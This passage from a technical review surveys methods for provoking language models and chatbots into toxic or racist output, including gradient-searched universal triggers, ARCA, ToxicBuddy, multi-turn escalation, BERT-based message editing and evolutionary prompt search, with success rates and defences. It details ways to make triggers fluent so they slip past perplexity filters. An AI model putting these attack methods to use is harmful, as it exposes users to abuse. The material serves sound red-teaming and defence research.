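The loss falls to 0.24. But suppose this trigger has no effect in the other two sentences, about drivers and neighbours, where the probability of "stupid" stays at 0.09. The average loss over the three sentences is then 1.69. A different trigger that raises the probability to only 0.40 in all three has an average loss of 0.92, so the search will keep that one. The logarithm penalises near-total failures heavily, which favours triggers that work fairly well in every sentence.

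The attacker needs the weights only to find the trigger. After that, anyone can paste it in front of a message, even without technical skill, which is why Wallace and colleagues consider universal triggers more dangerous than attacks made for a single input.

With GPT-2, the target can't be one word or one fixed sentence, because a good autoregressive model will continue whatever the user wrote. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for a type of content, using a collection of target texts y and this loss:

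average over y and x of Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)), where the sum runs over the tokens of y

Each term falls when the model gives the next token of a target text a higher probability. The researchers first used racist tweets as the targets and other tweets as the user inputs. They later found that thirty racist statements they had written themselves, with no user inputs, worked about as well, so an attacker doesn't need much data.

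### What the GPT-2 trigger did

The search on the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, returned a nonsensical six-token trigger ending in a name for a racial group. Wallace and colleagues read 100 texts that GPT-2 generated from this trigger. They judged 98% to be racial or offensive, and 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. When the input was the group name alone, 2% of the texts contained one.

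The 63% is the more useful number because a trigger that names a racial group will naturally lead to text about race, which may not be abusive. The comparison with 2% shows that the name alone isn't responsible, but 2% is a weak baseline. Wallace and colleagues don't report how often GPT-2 produced racist text after the best of many ordinary, hostile sentence openings about the same group, so their result doesn't show that the search works better than a person trying many prompts by hand.

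The trigger also worked on a GPT-2 three times as large, which produced explicitly racist text 58% of the time and wrote more fluently. With samples of about 100, a five-point gap could easily be chance. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) found in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* that the same trigger also made Meta's OPT-350M write racist text, but they don't give a rate.

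Subhash and colleagues also tested how each part of the trigger affected the output. When they deleted tokens from the left, racist outputs became less frequent but didn't stop until only the group name remained. When they tried all 24 orders of the trigger's four words, only 6 led to coherent racist text, and in 5 of those the group name came last. Replacing the group name with that of another ethnic group or nationality still led to offensive text, but when they replaced it with each of 100 random English words, only 5 produced problematic text. The nonsense words may make the text hostile while the last word determines its target, but this evidence comes from a single trigger.

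They propose that a trigger works as a compressed stand-in for the target texts. They averaged GPT-2's internal representations of each sentence and found the trigger close to racist text and far from friendly sentences about ethnic groups. Triggers for opposition to vaccines and for the flat-Earth theory were less precise. These also lay close to sentences that argued the other side, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote such sentences in response. So a trigger may control a text's topic more reliably than its attitude. That would fit the gap between 98% and 63%, since some of the texts could be about racism without being racist.

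### Can the same search make BERT insult people?

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, carried the search over to BERT and RoBERTa. They combined an input, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and looked for the trigger that made a chosen set of words most probable in the blank:

p(wanted) = Σ p(w | input, trigger), where the sum runs over the wanted words w

Attacking a BERT-style model is simpler than attacking GPT-2, because the loss depends on one blank instead of a whole text. The researchers shortlisted 10 to 100 tokens at a time and re-tested them on a separate batch of examples. They then picked the final trigger on held-out data and measured it on a test set, which guards against triggers that only looked good by luck.

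They wanted to find out what the models had learned. For film reviews, they looked for a trigger that would make the model fill the blank with one set of words if the review was positive and another if it was negative. BERT's accuracy rose from 63% with a handwritten prompt to 82% with the best trigger, and RoBERTa's rose from 85% to 91%. In a test of factual knowledge, BERT's most probable word was the right answer 31% of the time with handwritten prompts and 43% with triggers. A few tokens that mean little to a human reader can therefore strongly affect which word BERT chooses, without changing its weights.

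To turn AutoPrompt into an attack, an attacker would mainly have to replace the target words with insults. The attacker should also keep insults and similar words out of the trigger, as Shin and colleagues did with the correct answers. When Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed strongly negative words in their triggers, drawing words at random and keeping the best reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11%, almost as low as the 9% from gradient search. Gradient search may therefore not be worth the extra effort when obvious words are allowed.

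No published study seems to have optimised triggers to make BERT fill blanks with insults. The closest, *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), searched for triggers that make RoBERTa less likely to predict the correct hidden word in Wikipedia text. Many of the triggers it found resemble button and menu labels on web pages, probably because RoBERTa's training data included poorly cleaned web pages.

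Xu and colleagues then tried the triggers on classifiers that answer by filling in a blank, for instance by calling a post "hate" or "harmless" speech. An attacker with three five-token triggers to choose from could change an average of 50% of the correct answers, compared with 18% for random words. The triggers from RoBERTa also changed 41% of the answers of similar classifiers built on BERT. However, the triggers made the models choose wrong words, which are rarely insults. Triggers that the team adapted for classifiers with an ordinary output layer did little better than random words. *LinkPrompt* (2024) describes a similar search with an extra term that makes the trigger tokens fit together more naturally.

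Other researchers have searched for prompts that bring out bias in BERT-style models. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes Auto-Debias (2022), which uses beam search to find the prompts that best expose gender or racial bias in the words a model puts in a blank. *General Phrase Debiaser* (2023) applies a related search to BERT and two smaller related models. Both methods then use the prompts in training to remove the bias. But a prompt can expose bias well without making the model produce abusive text.

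The claim that a gradient search could find triggers for insults on BERT is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one. BERT's gradients are available to anyone, AutoPrompt can make BERT fill the blank with other words, and Ousidhoum and colleagues found that BERT already gives toxic words a high probability in many harmless sentences. But nobody knows how often such triggers would succeed, or whether they would work much better than well-chosen ordinary sentences, such as the worst ones Nozza and colleagues found. There is even less evidence about whole sentences that BERT writes by resampling. A trigger that stays in place would influence every resampling step, but its effect on the finished text could be strong or weak.

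With a ten-token trigger, Subhash and colleagues reduced the accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 89.2% to 0.4% on positive reviews. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that triggers made on an older type of network cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14% to 51%. Both attacks made a classifier return wrong labels, so they don't show whether a trigger can make a model write toxic text.

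A more worrying case is a system that answers questions by copying a phrase from a document, which BERT is well suited to do. Like a chatbot that picks from stored replies, such a system doesn't write offensive text but can still deliver it to users. Wallace and colleagues surrounded a phrase about killing Americans with trigger tokens and put it at the start of each document. The model used in the search for triggers gave this phrase as its answer to 32% of "why" questions. Another model, not used in the search, did so for 50%, and for 73% after they removed some of the trigger tokens. They didn't try this attack on BERT.

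### Searching for the prompt and the output together

The methods so far need a list of wanted words or texts, but an attacker may not know in advance which insults a model is most likely to write. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA, an algorithm that searches for the prompt and the output at the same time. It maximises

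φ(prompt, output) + λ log p(output | prompt)

The function φ measures how well the pair fits a description, such as "harmless prompt, toxic output". The other term ensures the model would write this output after this prompt, and λ sets the balance between the two. ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output.

The usual score doesn't work well for output tokens. The gradient at an output token measures how the token affects the probability of what comes after it, but not how likely the model was to write the token itself. Nothing comes after the last output token, so this effect is zero there. ARCA calculates the missing part exactly, since a single forward pass gives the probability of every possible token at that position.

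ARCA also averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token. In the toy example with A, B and C, the average of the gradients at B and C is (0, −1). The candidates then score 0, −1 and −2, which correctly puts C first. A different random draw could still produce the wrong order, so it re-tests its shortlist too.

Jones and colleagues first tried to make models write specific toxic comments of one to three tokens. Even with full access to the model, every method failed more often than it succeeded on the three-token comments. Some comments may be impossible to produce as the model's most probable continuation. Among the comments that at least one method got GPT-2 to produce, ARCA succeeded in 58% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 29%.

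ARCA did much better when any toxic output counted as a success. It reliably found pairs of a harmless prompt and a toxic output on GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, while AutoPrompt never found one. Some of the prompts were openings about celebrities that GPT-2 completed with sexual insults or accusations of serious crimes. But Jones and colleagues counted a prompt as harmless if each of its tokens was harmless by itself, and some of these openings were already insinuations. They scored single tokens because the search had found ways to fool classifiers that read the whole text.

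Of 100 prompts that made GPT-2 write a toxic comment, about 20 also worked on GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had not released. This matters because automated methods for finding toxic prompts often need access to a model's internal states, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). Most of the prompts failed on GPT-3, but an attacker can make hundreds on a free model and try them all.

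### Working backwards from the insult

A language model trained on text in reverse order predicts what came before a passage instead of what comes next. If an attacker gives it an insult, it suggests openings that might have led to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an opening given the insult is proportional to

p(insult | opening) × p(opening)

A good reverse model therefore ranks openings highly if they are both effective and plausible as text. But an opening can also rank highly just because it is common, so the attacker still has to test the openings on the target model.

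*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* describes such an attack on Pythia-160m, a small open model. It used a reverse model of the same size to guide a beam search for openings that made toxic statements probable. These openings beat those found by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that builds on the search by Wallace and colleagues by trying many random swaps from the shortlist and keeping the best. They were also more likely than GCG's to draw toxic replies from Llama 2, a much larger model from Meta, plausibly because natural openings rely on patterns that most models learn from similar text, whereas gibberish exploits the quirks of one model.

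Researchers have also used gradient searches to find triggers for assistants trained to refuse harmful requests. But *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the triggers transfer inconsistently between models, and particularly poorly to models with this kind of safety training.

### Letting a classifier define the target

Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) used no target texts in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. In their method, the model writes a reply to the prompt, and a classifier estimates how safe the reply is. The method then passes the gradient of this estimate back through the classifier and the model to the prompt.

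An attacker normally can't use gradient descent to choose a trigger's tokens, because picking a token is a yes-or-no choice that has no gradient. Wichers and colleagues used the Gumbel softmax to replace each choice with a weighted mixture of all tokens, mostly concentrated on one. The mixture can change by small amounts, so gradient descent works on it. At the end, they kept only the most heavily weighted token in each position.

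The attacks targeted a 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, and each method produced 200 six-token prompts. One variant penalizes unnatural prompts, and in another the classifier receives only the reply. The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe reply according to different judges, counting duplicates once. The human-written prompts are first messages from a dataset in which people tried to provoke a chatbot.

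| Method | Classifier used in the search | Independent classifier, prompt and reply | Independent classifier, reply only | Perspective, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 71% | 33% | 12% | 14% |
| With penalty for unnatural prompts | 94% | 86% | 62% | 61% |
| Classifier sees only the reply | 24% | 42% | 57% | 21% |
| Human-written prompts | 1% | 3% | 4% | 8% |

The basic method succeeded mostly by fooling its own classifier. Its success rate dropped from 71% to 12% when an independent classifier scored the replies alone, and some of the "unsafe" replies were meaningless characters.

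The variant with the penalty looks best, but two of the researchers rated its prompts 4.1 out of 5 for toxicity on average, so LaMDA was mostly responding to abuse. The variant whose classifier was given only the reply used much milder prompts, with an average of 1.9, and is a better model of an attack with harmless-looking input. Its 57% is probably too high, because many of the replies involved politics, which the classifier counted as unsafe, and two thirds were in German, where the classifier may be less reliable. Perspective's 21% is probably closer to the rate of toxic replies, and is still well above the 8% for human-written prompts.

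This advantage disappeared when Wichers and colleagues attacked a LaMDA model that they had trained to give safer replies. According to Perspective's scores, the variant with milder prompts succeeded only 5% of the time, compared with 9% for human-written prompts. The basic method still reached 20%, partly by getting the model to write an antisemitic symbol made of brackets. Mild prompts that made the safer model abusive were therefore hard to find even with the weights, though this was one small model and a search over only six tokens.

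### Why triggers look like gibberish

Most of these searches return strings that no customer would type. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace this to the loss. A search that only maximises the probability of an answer a after a prompt q has no reason to prefer sentences. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ strings of ten tokens, and nearly all are gibberish, so the string with the lowest loss probably is too. Their remedy is to count the probability of the prompt as well:

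−log p(a | q) − log p(q)

Suppose a nonsense string makes the answer 90% likely but has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰ as text, while a normal question makes the answer 60% likely and has a probability of 10⁻¹². The original loss is 0.1 for the nonsense and 0.5 for the question, so minimizing it selects the nonsense. With the extra term, the totals are 69.2 and 28.1, so minimizing the loss selects the question.

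When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the extra term to GCG, the prompts were still clearly less fluent than real questions. Their own method starts with a question from a reverse language model and replaces, inserts and deletes tokens at random. It accepts or rejects each change with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Goyal and colleagues used to sample sentences from BERT. On 371 pairs of questions and answers, it gave the most fluent prompts of all the methods, though they made the right answer slightly less likely than the original questions did. Plain GCG's prompts made the right answer more likely, but they were gibberish.

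This experiment used trivia questions and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so it isn't evidence about toxic output. But the method would work the same way with an insult in place of the answer, and a fluent trigger is harder to screen out than nonsense. Arockiaraj and colleagues made their triggers more readable by allowing only common patterns of word types, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalising sequences to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. The classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell to 4%, but the triggers were phrases describing something as disgusting or worthless, which might well change a human reader's judgment of the review too.

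## Can an attacker who sees only the replies make a chatbot abusive?

An attacker who sees only the replies can make at least older and smaller chatbots abusive, although most individual attempts fail. A customer typing into a chat window can't compute the model's gradients but can see which messages draw a bad reply, and researchers have automated this trial and error. They have also looked for messages that read like normal conversation, because a company can easily filter out the gibberish that gradient searches tend to produce. The targets were chatbots that write their own replies. Researchers used BERT-style models mostly to edit the attacker's messages or to judge whether a reply was toxic.

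### Making a trigger fit the conversation

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it))

In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) measured a perplexity of about 39 for ordinary conversations that DialoGPT, a chatbot Microsoft built on GPT-2, held with itself. This means that a language model predicting the text was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 39 equally likely tokens. Universal triggers from the gradient search by Wallace and colleagues had an average perplexity of about ten million. A filter that rejected every message with a perplexity above 1,000 would stop most such triggers and probably few messages from normal customers. Because the triggers are gibberish, they are also little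 use against a voice assistant, whose speech recognition turns whatever it hears into ordinary language.

Mehrabi and colleagues first added a term to the search to reward triggers that are probable as text, much like the extra term in BayesPrompt. This reduced the perplexity to about 10,000, still far above that of normal text, and the triggers were unrelated to the two speakers' conversation.

They then used the gradient search to find only single words. They gave DialoGPT one of these words and the conversation so far, and had it write ten candidates for the attacker's next line. They sent the one that a group of toxicity classifiers scored highest. These lines had a perplexity of about 160. Finding the words requires the model's weights, so the attack isn't purely query-only, but the rest needs only a chatbot that can write a plausible line.

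Mehrabi and colleagues tested the attack on DialoGPT in 100 conversations, half of which started from neutral Wikipedia topics and half from more sensitive Reddit ones. The attacker's line came in the third turn. Three people then rated each conversation. They found about 20% of the replies toxic, whether the attack used gibberish, the more probable triggers or the fluent lines, and rated the fluent lines as the most coherent and relevant. Starting from a neutral topic didn't make the attack less effective.

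However, the fluent lines were mostly rude, with an average toxicity score of 0.61. DialoGPT's replies to them averaged 0.21. When the researchers instead sent the mildest of the ten candidates, which averaged 0.10, the replies averaged only 0.11. A perplexity filter would miss the successful version of this attack, but a toxicity classifier on incoming messages would probably catch much of it. The researchers also tried to provoke DialoGPT by hand and succeeded 10% of the time.

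### Masking the words that provoked the reply

The same paper proposes a defence meant to keep the conversation going. Toxic-bert, a BERT classifier from the Detoxify project, first checks each reply. If the reply is toxic, one program finds the word in it that contributed most to this label, and another finds the word in the attacker's message that contributed most to the chatbot's choice of that word. The chatbot then masks the word in the attacker's message and writes a new reply. If the new reply is also toxic, the process repeats with more words masked.

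As measured by Toxic-bert, the defence removed every toxic reply. Masking one word was always enough for most of the attacks, and was enough in almost 90% of cases for the attack with the more probable triggers. But the defence also uses Toxic-bert to determine when to stop, so Toxic-bert's scores are biased in its favour. Mehrabi and colleagues also applied one round of the defence to GPT-2's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and counted toxic outputs with three classifiers. The number fell by 81% as measured by Toxic-bert, 31% by Perspective and 23% by a classifier from Meta's chatbot researchers. The true improvement was probably closer to the two lower figures. On the attacks that the researchers had typed by hand, one round removed 70% of the toxic replies.

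A company usually doesn't know which word is the trigger, so it can't simply mask that word. Even when Mehrabi and colleagues gave the defence the trigger, masking it prevented only 75% of the toxic replies to the rudest lines and no toxic replies to the mildest. The words DialoGPT had written after the trigger could be more provocative than the trigger itself.

An older defence changes the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics whenever the chatbot is about to say something toxic. It is only as reliable as the classifier that detects the toxic reply, and the raters found its replies irrelevant. Masking gave more relevant and fluent replies, though the raters saw only 27 conversations per defence. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail on insults that don't depend on any particular word.

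### Harmless questions that draw toxic replies

In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues looked for non-toxic messages that draw toxic replies. They first sent two open chatbots posts from Reddit and from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for hate speech. The chatbots were the smallest version of Meta's BlenderBot and a larger model trained on Twitter conversations. They scored every post and reply with Perspective and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic.

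The small BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 11.3% of the toxic 4chan posts and 7.3% of the non-toxic ones. Non-toxic posts still drew more of the toxic replies (5.21% of all exchanges, compared with 3.17% for toxic posts) because there were far more of them. The "non-toxic" label is generous, since it covers many loaded questions about race, gender and politics that scored below 0.5. Questions drew toxic replies more often than statements did, and some of the questions were so general that they could have been about anything.

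In the ToxicBuddy attack, the attacker collects the non-toxic posts that drew toxic replies, then trains GPT-2 further on them to write similar messages. Against the Twitter chatbot, the share of exchanges in which a non-toxic message drew a toxic reply rose from 2.68% with the original posts to 23.47% with the new messages. Against the small BlenderBot, it fell from 5.21% to 2.70%.

Si and colleagues then sent the messages they had developed on the Twitter chatbot to three other chatbots. This is the more realistic test for a company, because the attacker does all the trial and error elsewhere, so the company doesn't see a suspiciously large number of queries. The table gives the share of exchanges in which a non-toxic message got a toxic reply.

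| Messages | BlenderBot, medium | BlenderBot, large | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic RealToxicityPrompts | 0.03% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Polite small talk | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| Provocations written by people | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |
| ToxicBuddy | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| ToxicBuddy, best variant | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.70% |

The attack variant that worked best on BlenderBot learned only from the groups of posts that had drawn the most toxic replies. The one that worked best on DialoGPT started each message with one of 30 three-word openings that were common among the successful posts.

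ToxicBuddy's messages clearly worked better than ordinary ones, but some of these comparisons overstate its advantage. RealToxicityPrompts are halves of sentences, and a chatbot designed for complete messages may respond to them blandly. Many of the provocations written by people were themselves toxic, so they couldn't count as successes in this table even when they drew toxic replies. The fairest comparison would be with unselected 4chan posts, which drew toxic replies from the first two chatbots fairly often without any training.

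Perspective's errors also affect the numbers. Three of the researchers labelled 950 messages and replies themselves. They agreed with 53% of Perspective's toxic labels, and Perspective had found 64% of the texts they considered toxic. These errors partly cancel out. If the same rates hold for the replies in the table, the true number of toxic replies is 0.53 / 0.64, or 83%, of the reported number. That would reduce DialoGPT's 8.27% to 6.8%. A stricter classifier labelled only 3.70% of DialoGPT's replies unsafe. With the three-word openings, that classifier's figure fell to 3.27% while Perspective's rose to 10.70%, so this variant may only have been better at producing text that Perspective wrongly labels toxic.

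Si and colleagues tested three defences, including distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The medium BlenderBot, a distilled copy of the large one, gave about half as many toxic replies, though this may have been because it is smaller. They also trained the large BlenderBot further on SaFeRDialogues, a set of 10,000 conversations in which someone objects to an offensive remark and the other speaker responds gracefully. This reduced its rate of toxic replies from 6.67% to 2.77%, but the three-word openings still produced toxic replies 5.73% of the time.

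A safety filter that blocks replies it classifies as unsafe worked best, reducing the rates to 0.37% for the medium BlenderBot, 0.80% for the large BlenderBot and 2.93% for DialoGPT. The replies were graded by Perspective rather than by the filter itself, which makes this result more convincing than the 100% that Mehrabi and colleagues reported. However, a user who asks a harmless question may get no proper answer.

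### Escalating over several turns

A chatbot usually takes the earlier conversation into account, so a message that is harmless alone can be provocative later on. In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) sent DialoGPT five loaded questions from ToxicBuddy, each in a separate conversation, and every reply scored below 0.5. When they asked all five in one conversation, the last reply scored 0.67, compared with 0.34 for the same question alone. DialoGPT chooses its words partly at random, so this single example could be due to chance.

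ToxicChat is an attacking chatbot built to test the idea properly. It is a copy of DialoGPT that learned to escalate by training on 1,000 artificial conversations of ten sentences each. Online comments with known toxicity scores were arranged so that each conversation started with a mild comment and ended with a very toxic one. The comments in a conversation were otherwise unrelated, so the only consistent pattern was the rising toxicity. After training, ToxicChat talked to other chatbots for five turns.

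When ToxicChat had learned from comments in the rising order, 42% of its conversations with the medium DialoGPT contained a toxic reply, compared with 10% when it had learned from randomly ordered comments.

The choice of opening sentence may also have helped. Chen and colleagues ran 500 conversations and kept 205 opening sentences that had led to a toxic reply at some point. With these openings, ToxicChat drew at least one toxic reply in 34% of conversations with the large BlenderBot, 67% with the small one and 65% with the large DialoGPT. Only 37 of the 205 sentences drew a toxic reply when sent alone, so tests with single messages would have missed the other 82%. But ToxicChat also wrote the messages that followed, and one of those may have caused the toxic reply instead.

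These high rates include replies to toxic messages. When only toxic replies to non-toxic messages count, the rates fall to between 10% and 12% per conversation, with five chances in each. If every turn is equally risky, that is 2.1% to 2.5% per turn, which is lower than ToxicBuddy's rate per message on similar chatbots, though the two studies used different versions and settings. With only 100 conversations per test, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Provocations written by people matched ToxicChat's 12% against the large DialoGPT. The study therefore shows that a hostile conversation can make a chatbot toxic within five turns, but it is weak evidence that escalating through non-toxic messages works better than sending single ones.

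Chen and colleagues also cite Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that when a chatbot version of DeepMind's Gopher gave offensive replies early in a dialogue, it tended to give more offensive ones later. This is plausible for any model that predicts how a text will continue, since an insult in the text makes further insults more likely. The finding also suggests that a company should stop the first toxic reply, or at least remove it from the conversation the chatbot uses as context.

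Distillation was an unreliable defence. Against the version of ToxicChat that had learned from the rising order, the large BlenderBot gave a toxic reply in 33% of conversations. The distilled medium BlenderBot did so in 5%, but the small one, also distilled, did so in 60%. The safety filter was more consistent, lowering the rate from 60% to 10% for the small BlenderBot, from 33% to 2% for the large one, and from 41% to 9% for the large DialoGPT.

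### Editing a message with BERT

BERT is well suited to deciding which words of a message to change, though it can't hold a conversation. *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTATION, an attacker built on BERT. It reads the conversation and the user's next message, then chooses for every token whether to keep it, replace it, delete it or insert another one. It can then edit the result again, and two rounds worked best. In one example, it turned a question about whether people should be insulted for having an opinion into one in which the user called their own opinions stupid, and DialoGPT's reply agreed with the user.

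ROTATION learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out edits and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The reward is high when DialoGPT's reply is abusive, with penalties for edits that change the message's meaning or make it less fluent or more hostile. This training doesn't require DialoGPT's weights.

DialoGPT replies only after all the edits have been made, so its reply doesn't show which of them helped. A second network therefore learns to estimate how much each edit contributed. DialoGPT also needs a lot of computation for every reply, which makes learning from its replies slow. Ren and colleagues therefore trained ROTATION beforehand on existing messages, which they scrambled with a model that fills in blanks, so that it learned to undo the changes. Without this preparation, its success rate dropped from 28% to less than 6%.

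The researchers also calculated a strict success rate that counts identical messages only once, which matters because some attacks repeat themselves. ToxicBuddy's ordinary success rate was 42.5%, and its strict rate was 12.5%. ROTATION's strict rate was 28.4%. Before any editing, DialoGPT replied abusively to 9.2% of the messages. In a check with human raters, the strict rates were 35.6% for ROTATION and 22.8% for ToxicBuddy.

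Repeated attempts helped even more than clever editing. When Ren and colleagues allowed 18 attempts per message, ROTATION succeeded on 94% of messages, ToxicBuddy on 78%, and a crude attack that inserted randomly chosen hateful words on 49%. But ROTATION's messages became more hostile with more attempts. A classifier's abuse score for the message, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.29 after one attempt and 0.55 after 18, despite the penalty. The raters also judged that only 63% of ROTATION's single-attempt messages still fitted the original meaning.

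The attack transferred poorly to other chatbots. Ren and colleagues took the edits they had developed on DialoGPT and tried them on Alpaca and Vicuna, two chatbots from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. For Alpaca, the strict rate rose from 10.4% with unedited messages to 14.6% with edited ones, and for Vicuna it rose from 13.0% to 14.4%. An attacker would probably have to train ROTATION on each new target, which takes many queries and could attract attention.

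### Training a model to write provocations

Instead of editing existing messages, an attacker can train a language model to write new ones. Perez and colleagues (2022) treated this as a reinforcement learning problem, as *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) explains. The generator writes a prompt, the target replies, and a classifier scores the reply for toxicity. Training then maximises

average toxicity score of the replies − β × distance between the generator and a reference model

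The reference model is usually the generator as it was before training, and β sets how much the generator may change. The generator can drift into strange text that merely fools the classifier if β is small. A large β keeps its prompts normal, but the generator then learns little about the target's weaknesses.

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), a classifier labelled as toxic less than 1% of the text the target wrote without a prompt, but 31% of its replies to generators trained this way. The generators had learned to bring up subjects such as men, women, homosexuality and the police, and their prompts were milder than the replies. Because the baseline text was unprompted, some of the increase may come simply from raising sensitive subjects, which a person could do by hand.

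A generator trained this way tends to find one successful prompt and repeat it. If one prompt gets replies with an average score of 0.9 and a very different one gets 0.8, training only to maximise the score favours the first, even though the second exposes a separate weakness. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* therefore adds a reward for variety. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) uses a GFlowNet, a method that trains the generator to write prompts in proportion to their reward. In the example, it would write the two prompts 53% and 47% of the time. Against a Llama 2 chat model, a generator trained with this method and then trained further on the successful prompts produced varied prompts at every level of toxicity, while a standard reinforcement learning method converged on a single highly toxic prompt.

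Other generators differ mainly in their starting point. *RedTopic* (2025) begins with an ordinary prompt and builds a provocation into its setting, which should help the attack cover more subjects. *Atoxia* (2024) starts with a toxic answer the attacker wants and trains a model to write both a question and the opening words of the answer. Supplying those opening words makes a refusal much less likely, because the chatbot only has to continue a reply that already seems to comply. Customers in a normal chat window can't do this, so the full attack mostly applies to people who run the chatbot's model themselves or have more flexible access to it.

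A generator doesn't always need training. In *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025), an existing language model writes a new prompt based on examples of prompts that worked and prompts that didn't. The target replies, an evaluator scores the reply, and the prompt joins the collection that supplies the next examples.

### Mutating, querying, scoring and selecting

Evolutionary search also reuses successful prompts, but changes them in small steps. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoTox, which keeps one prompt at a time. A language model rephrases it in five ways, each meant to draw a different kind of reply: homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist or generally toxic. The target answers all five in separate conversations, and Perspective scores the answers. The new prompt with the highest-scoring answer replaces the old prompt if that score is at least as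 high as the old one's.

Suppose the first prompt scores 0.10 and its five rewrites score 0.05, 0.12, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.15. EvoTox continues from the rewrite that scored 0.22. If none of the next five rewrites reaches 0.22, it keeps the current prompt and tries again. It repeats this for ten generations, which takes only about 50 queries.

A search like this can get stuck on a prompt that is good but hard to improve. One version of EvoTox therefore halves every score above 0.35, so a prompt that scores 0.40 counts as 0.20 and ranks below another that scores 0.30. This change raised the highest score in 63% of the comparisons. Another version gives the rewriting model its previous attempts, but this usually made the results worse, perhaps because the extra text interfered with the rewriting.

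Corbo and colleagues used EvoTox to attack four chat models, from Mistral with 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and repeated each search 100 times. They compared it with harmful questions chosen at random, two standard sets of harmful requests, 80 templates for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse) and AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method. In every comparison, a randomly chosen EvoTox run had more than a 90% chance of reaching a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen run of the other method. Psychologists and psychotherapists also found the replies EvoTox drew out more toxic, and people rated its prompts as more natural than the jailbreaks.

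In preliminary tests, the average score levelled off at around 0.35, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so even when the attack beat the other methods, it often didn't get a clearly abusive reply. The starting questions were also requests for harmful information, such as how to break into a network, which customers don't typically ask.

A jailbreak doesn't necessarily make a chatbot toxic. AutoDAN got the fewest refusals, but the replies it drew were much less toxic than those EvoTox drew. A model can fail badly while staying polite, for example by explaining how to commit a crime. A company that has tested its chatbot only for dangerous advice may therefore know little about how easily customers can make it abusive.

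An attacker also benefits from using a rewriting model without safety training. EvoTox reached higher scores when an uncensored version of Vicuna rewrote the prompts than when each target model rewrote them itself. Using a larger rewriting model did not consistently help.

### Filling blanks to improve a prompt

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) keeps a population of prompts and compares twelve ways of changing them. Two combine a pair of prompts, and the others alter a single prompt. The search started with 100 harmful questions and ran for 50 generations. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) was both the target and the model that rewrote the prompts.

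One of the twelve methods works like BERT. It masks a word of the prompt and fills the blank with another that fits the context. Shelar and Desell used Llama to fill the blank, but a BERT-style model could do it too. The table compares this method with some of the others. A result is unusable if the rewriting model refused or didn't follow the instructions, and "top prompts" are those that scored at least 70% as high as the best one so far.

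| Change to the prompt | Unusable results | Results among the top prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% |
| Hide a word and fill the blank | 28.0% | 5.6% |
| Paraphrase the whole prompt | 40.2% | 3.0% |
| Add typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% |
| Write a new prompt from the ten best | 44.0% | 8.3% |

Changing single words wasted fewer attempts than paraphrasing and produced top prompts about twice as often. Writing a new prompt from the ten best had the highest yield but a high failure rate. These rankings are uncertain because, after correcting for the number of comparisons, only filling blanks and one of the methods for combining prompts clearly differed in how often they produced top prompts.

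Every method lowered the toxicity score on average, by 0.06 for filling blanks and by 0.18 for writing a new prompt from the ten best. The search can still make progress because it keeps the rare improvements and discards most of the rest. Part of the average drop is probably due to chance. The target answers each prompt only once, so a prompt can become a parent because of one unusually high score, and the prompts made from it then look worse by comparison.

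The same problem affects the test of whether the prompts work on other models. Shelar and Desell took 437 of the best prompts, which averaged 0.34 on Llama 3.1, and sent each of them once to six other open models, where the averages were between 0.16 and 0.24. The average would probably have fallen somewhat even if they had sent the prompts to Llama 3.1 again, because they had chosen them for their high scores. So the prompts may transfer somewhat better than the averages suggest. A few still scored 0.4 or more on other models, and the highest reached 0.54. Refusals were the main protection for one of the smaller Llama models, which refused 44% of the prompts.

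### Keeping several families of prompts

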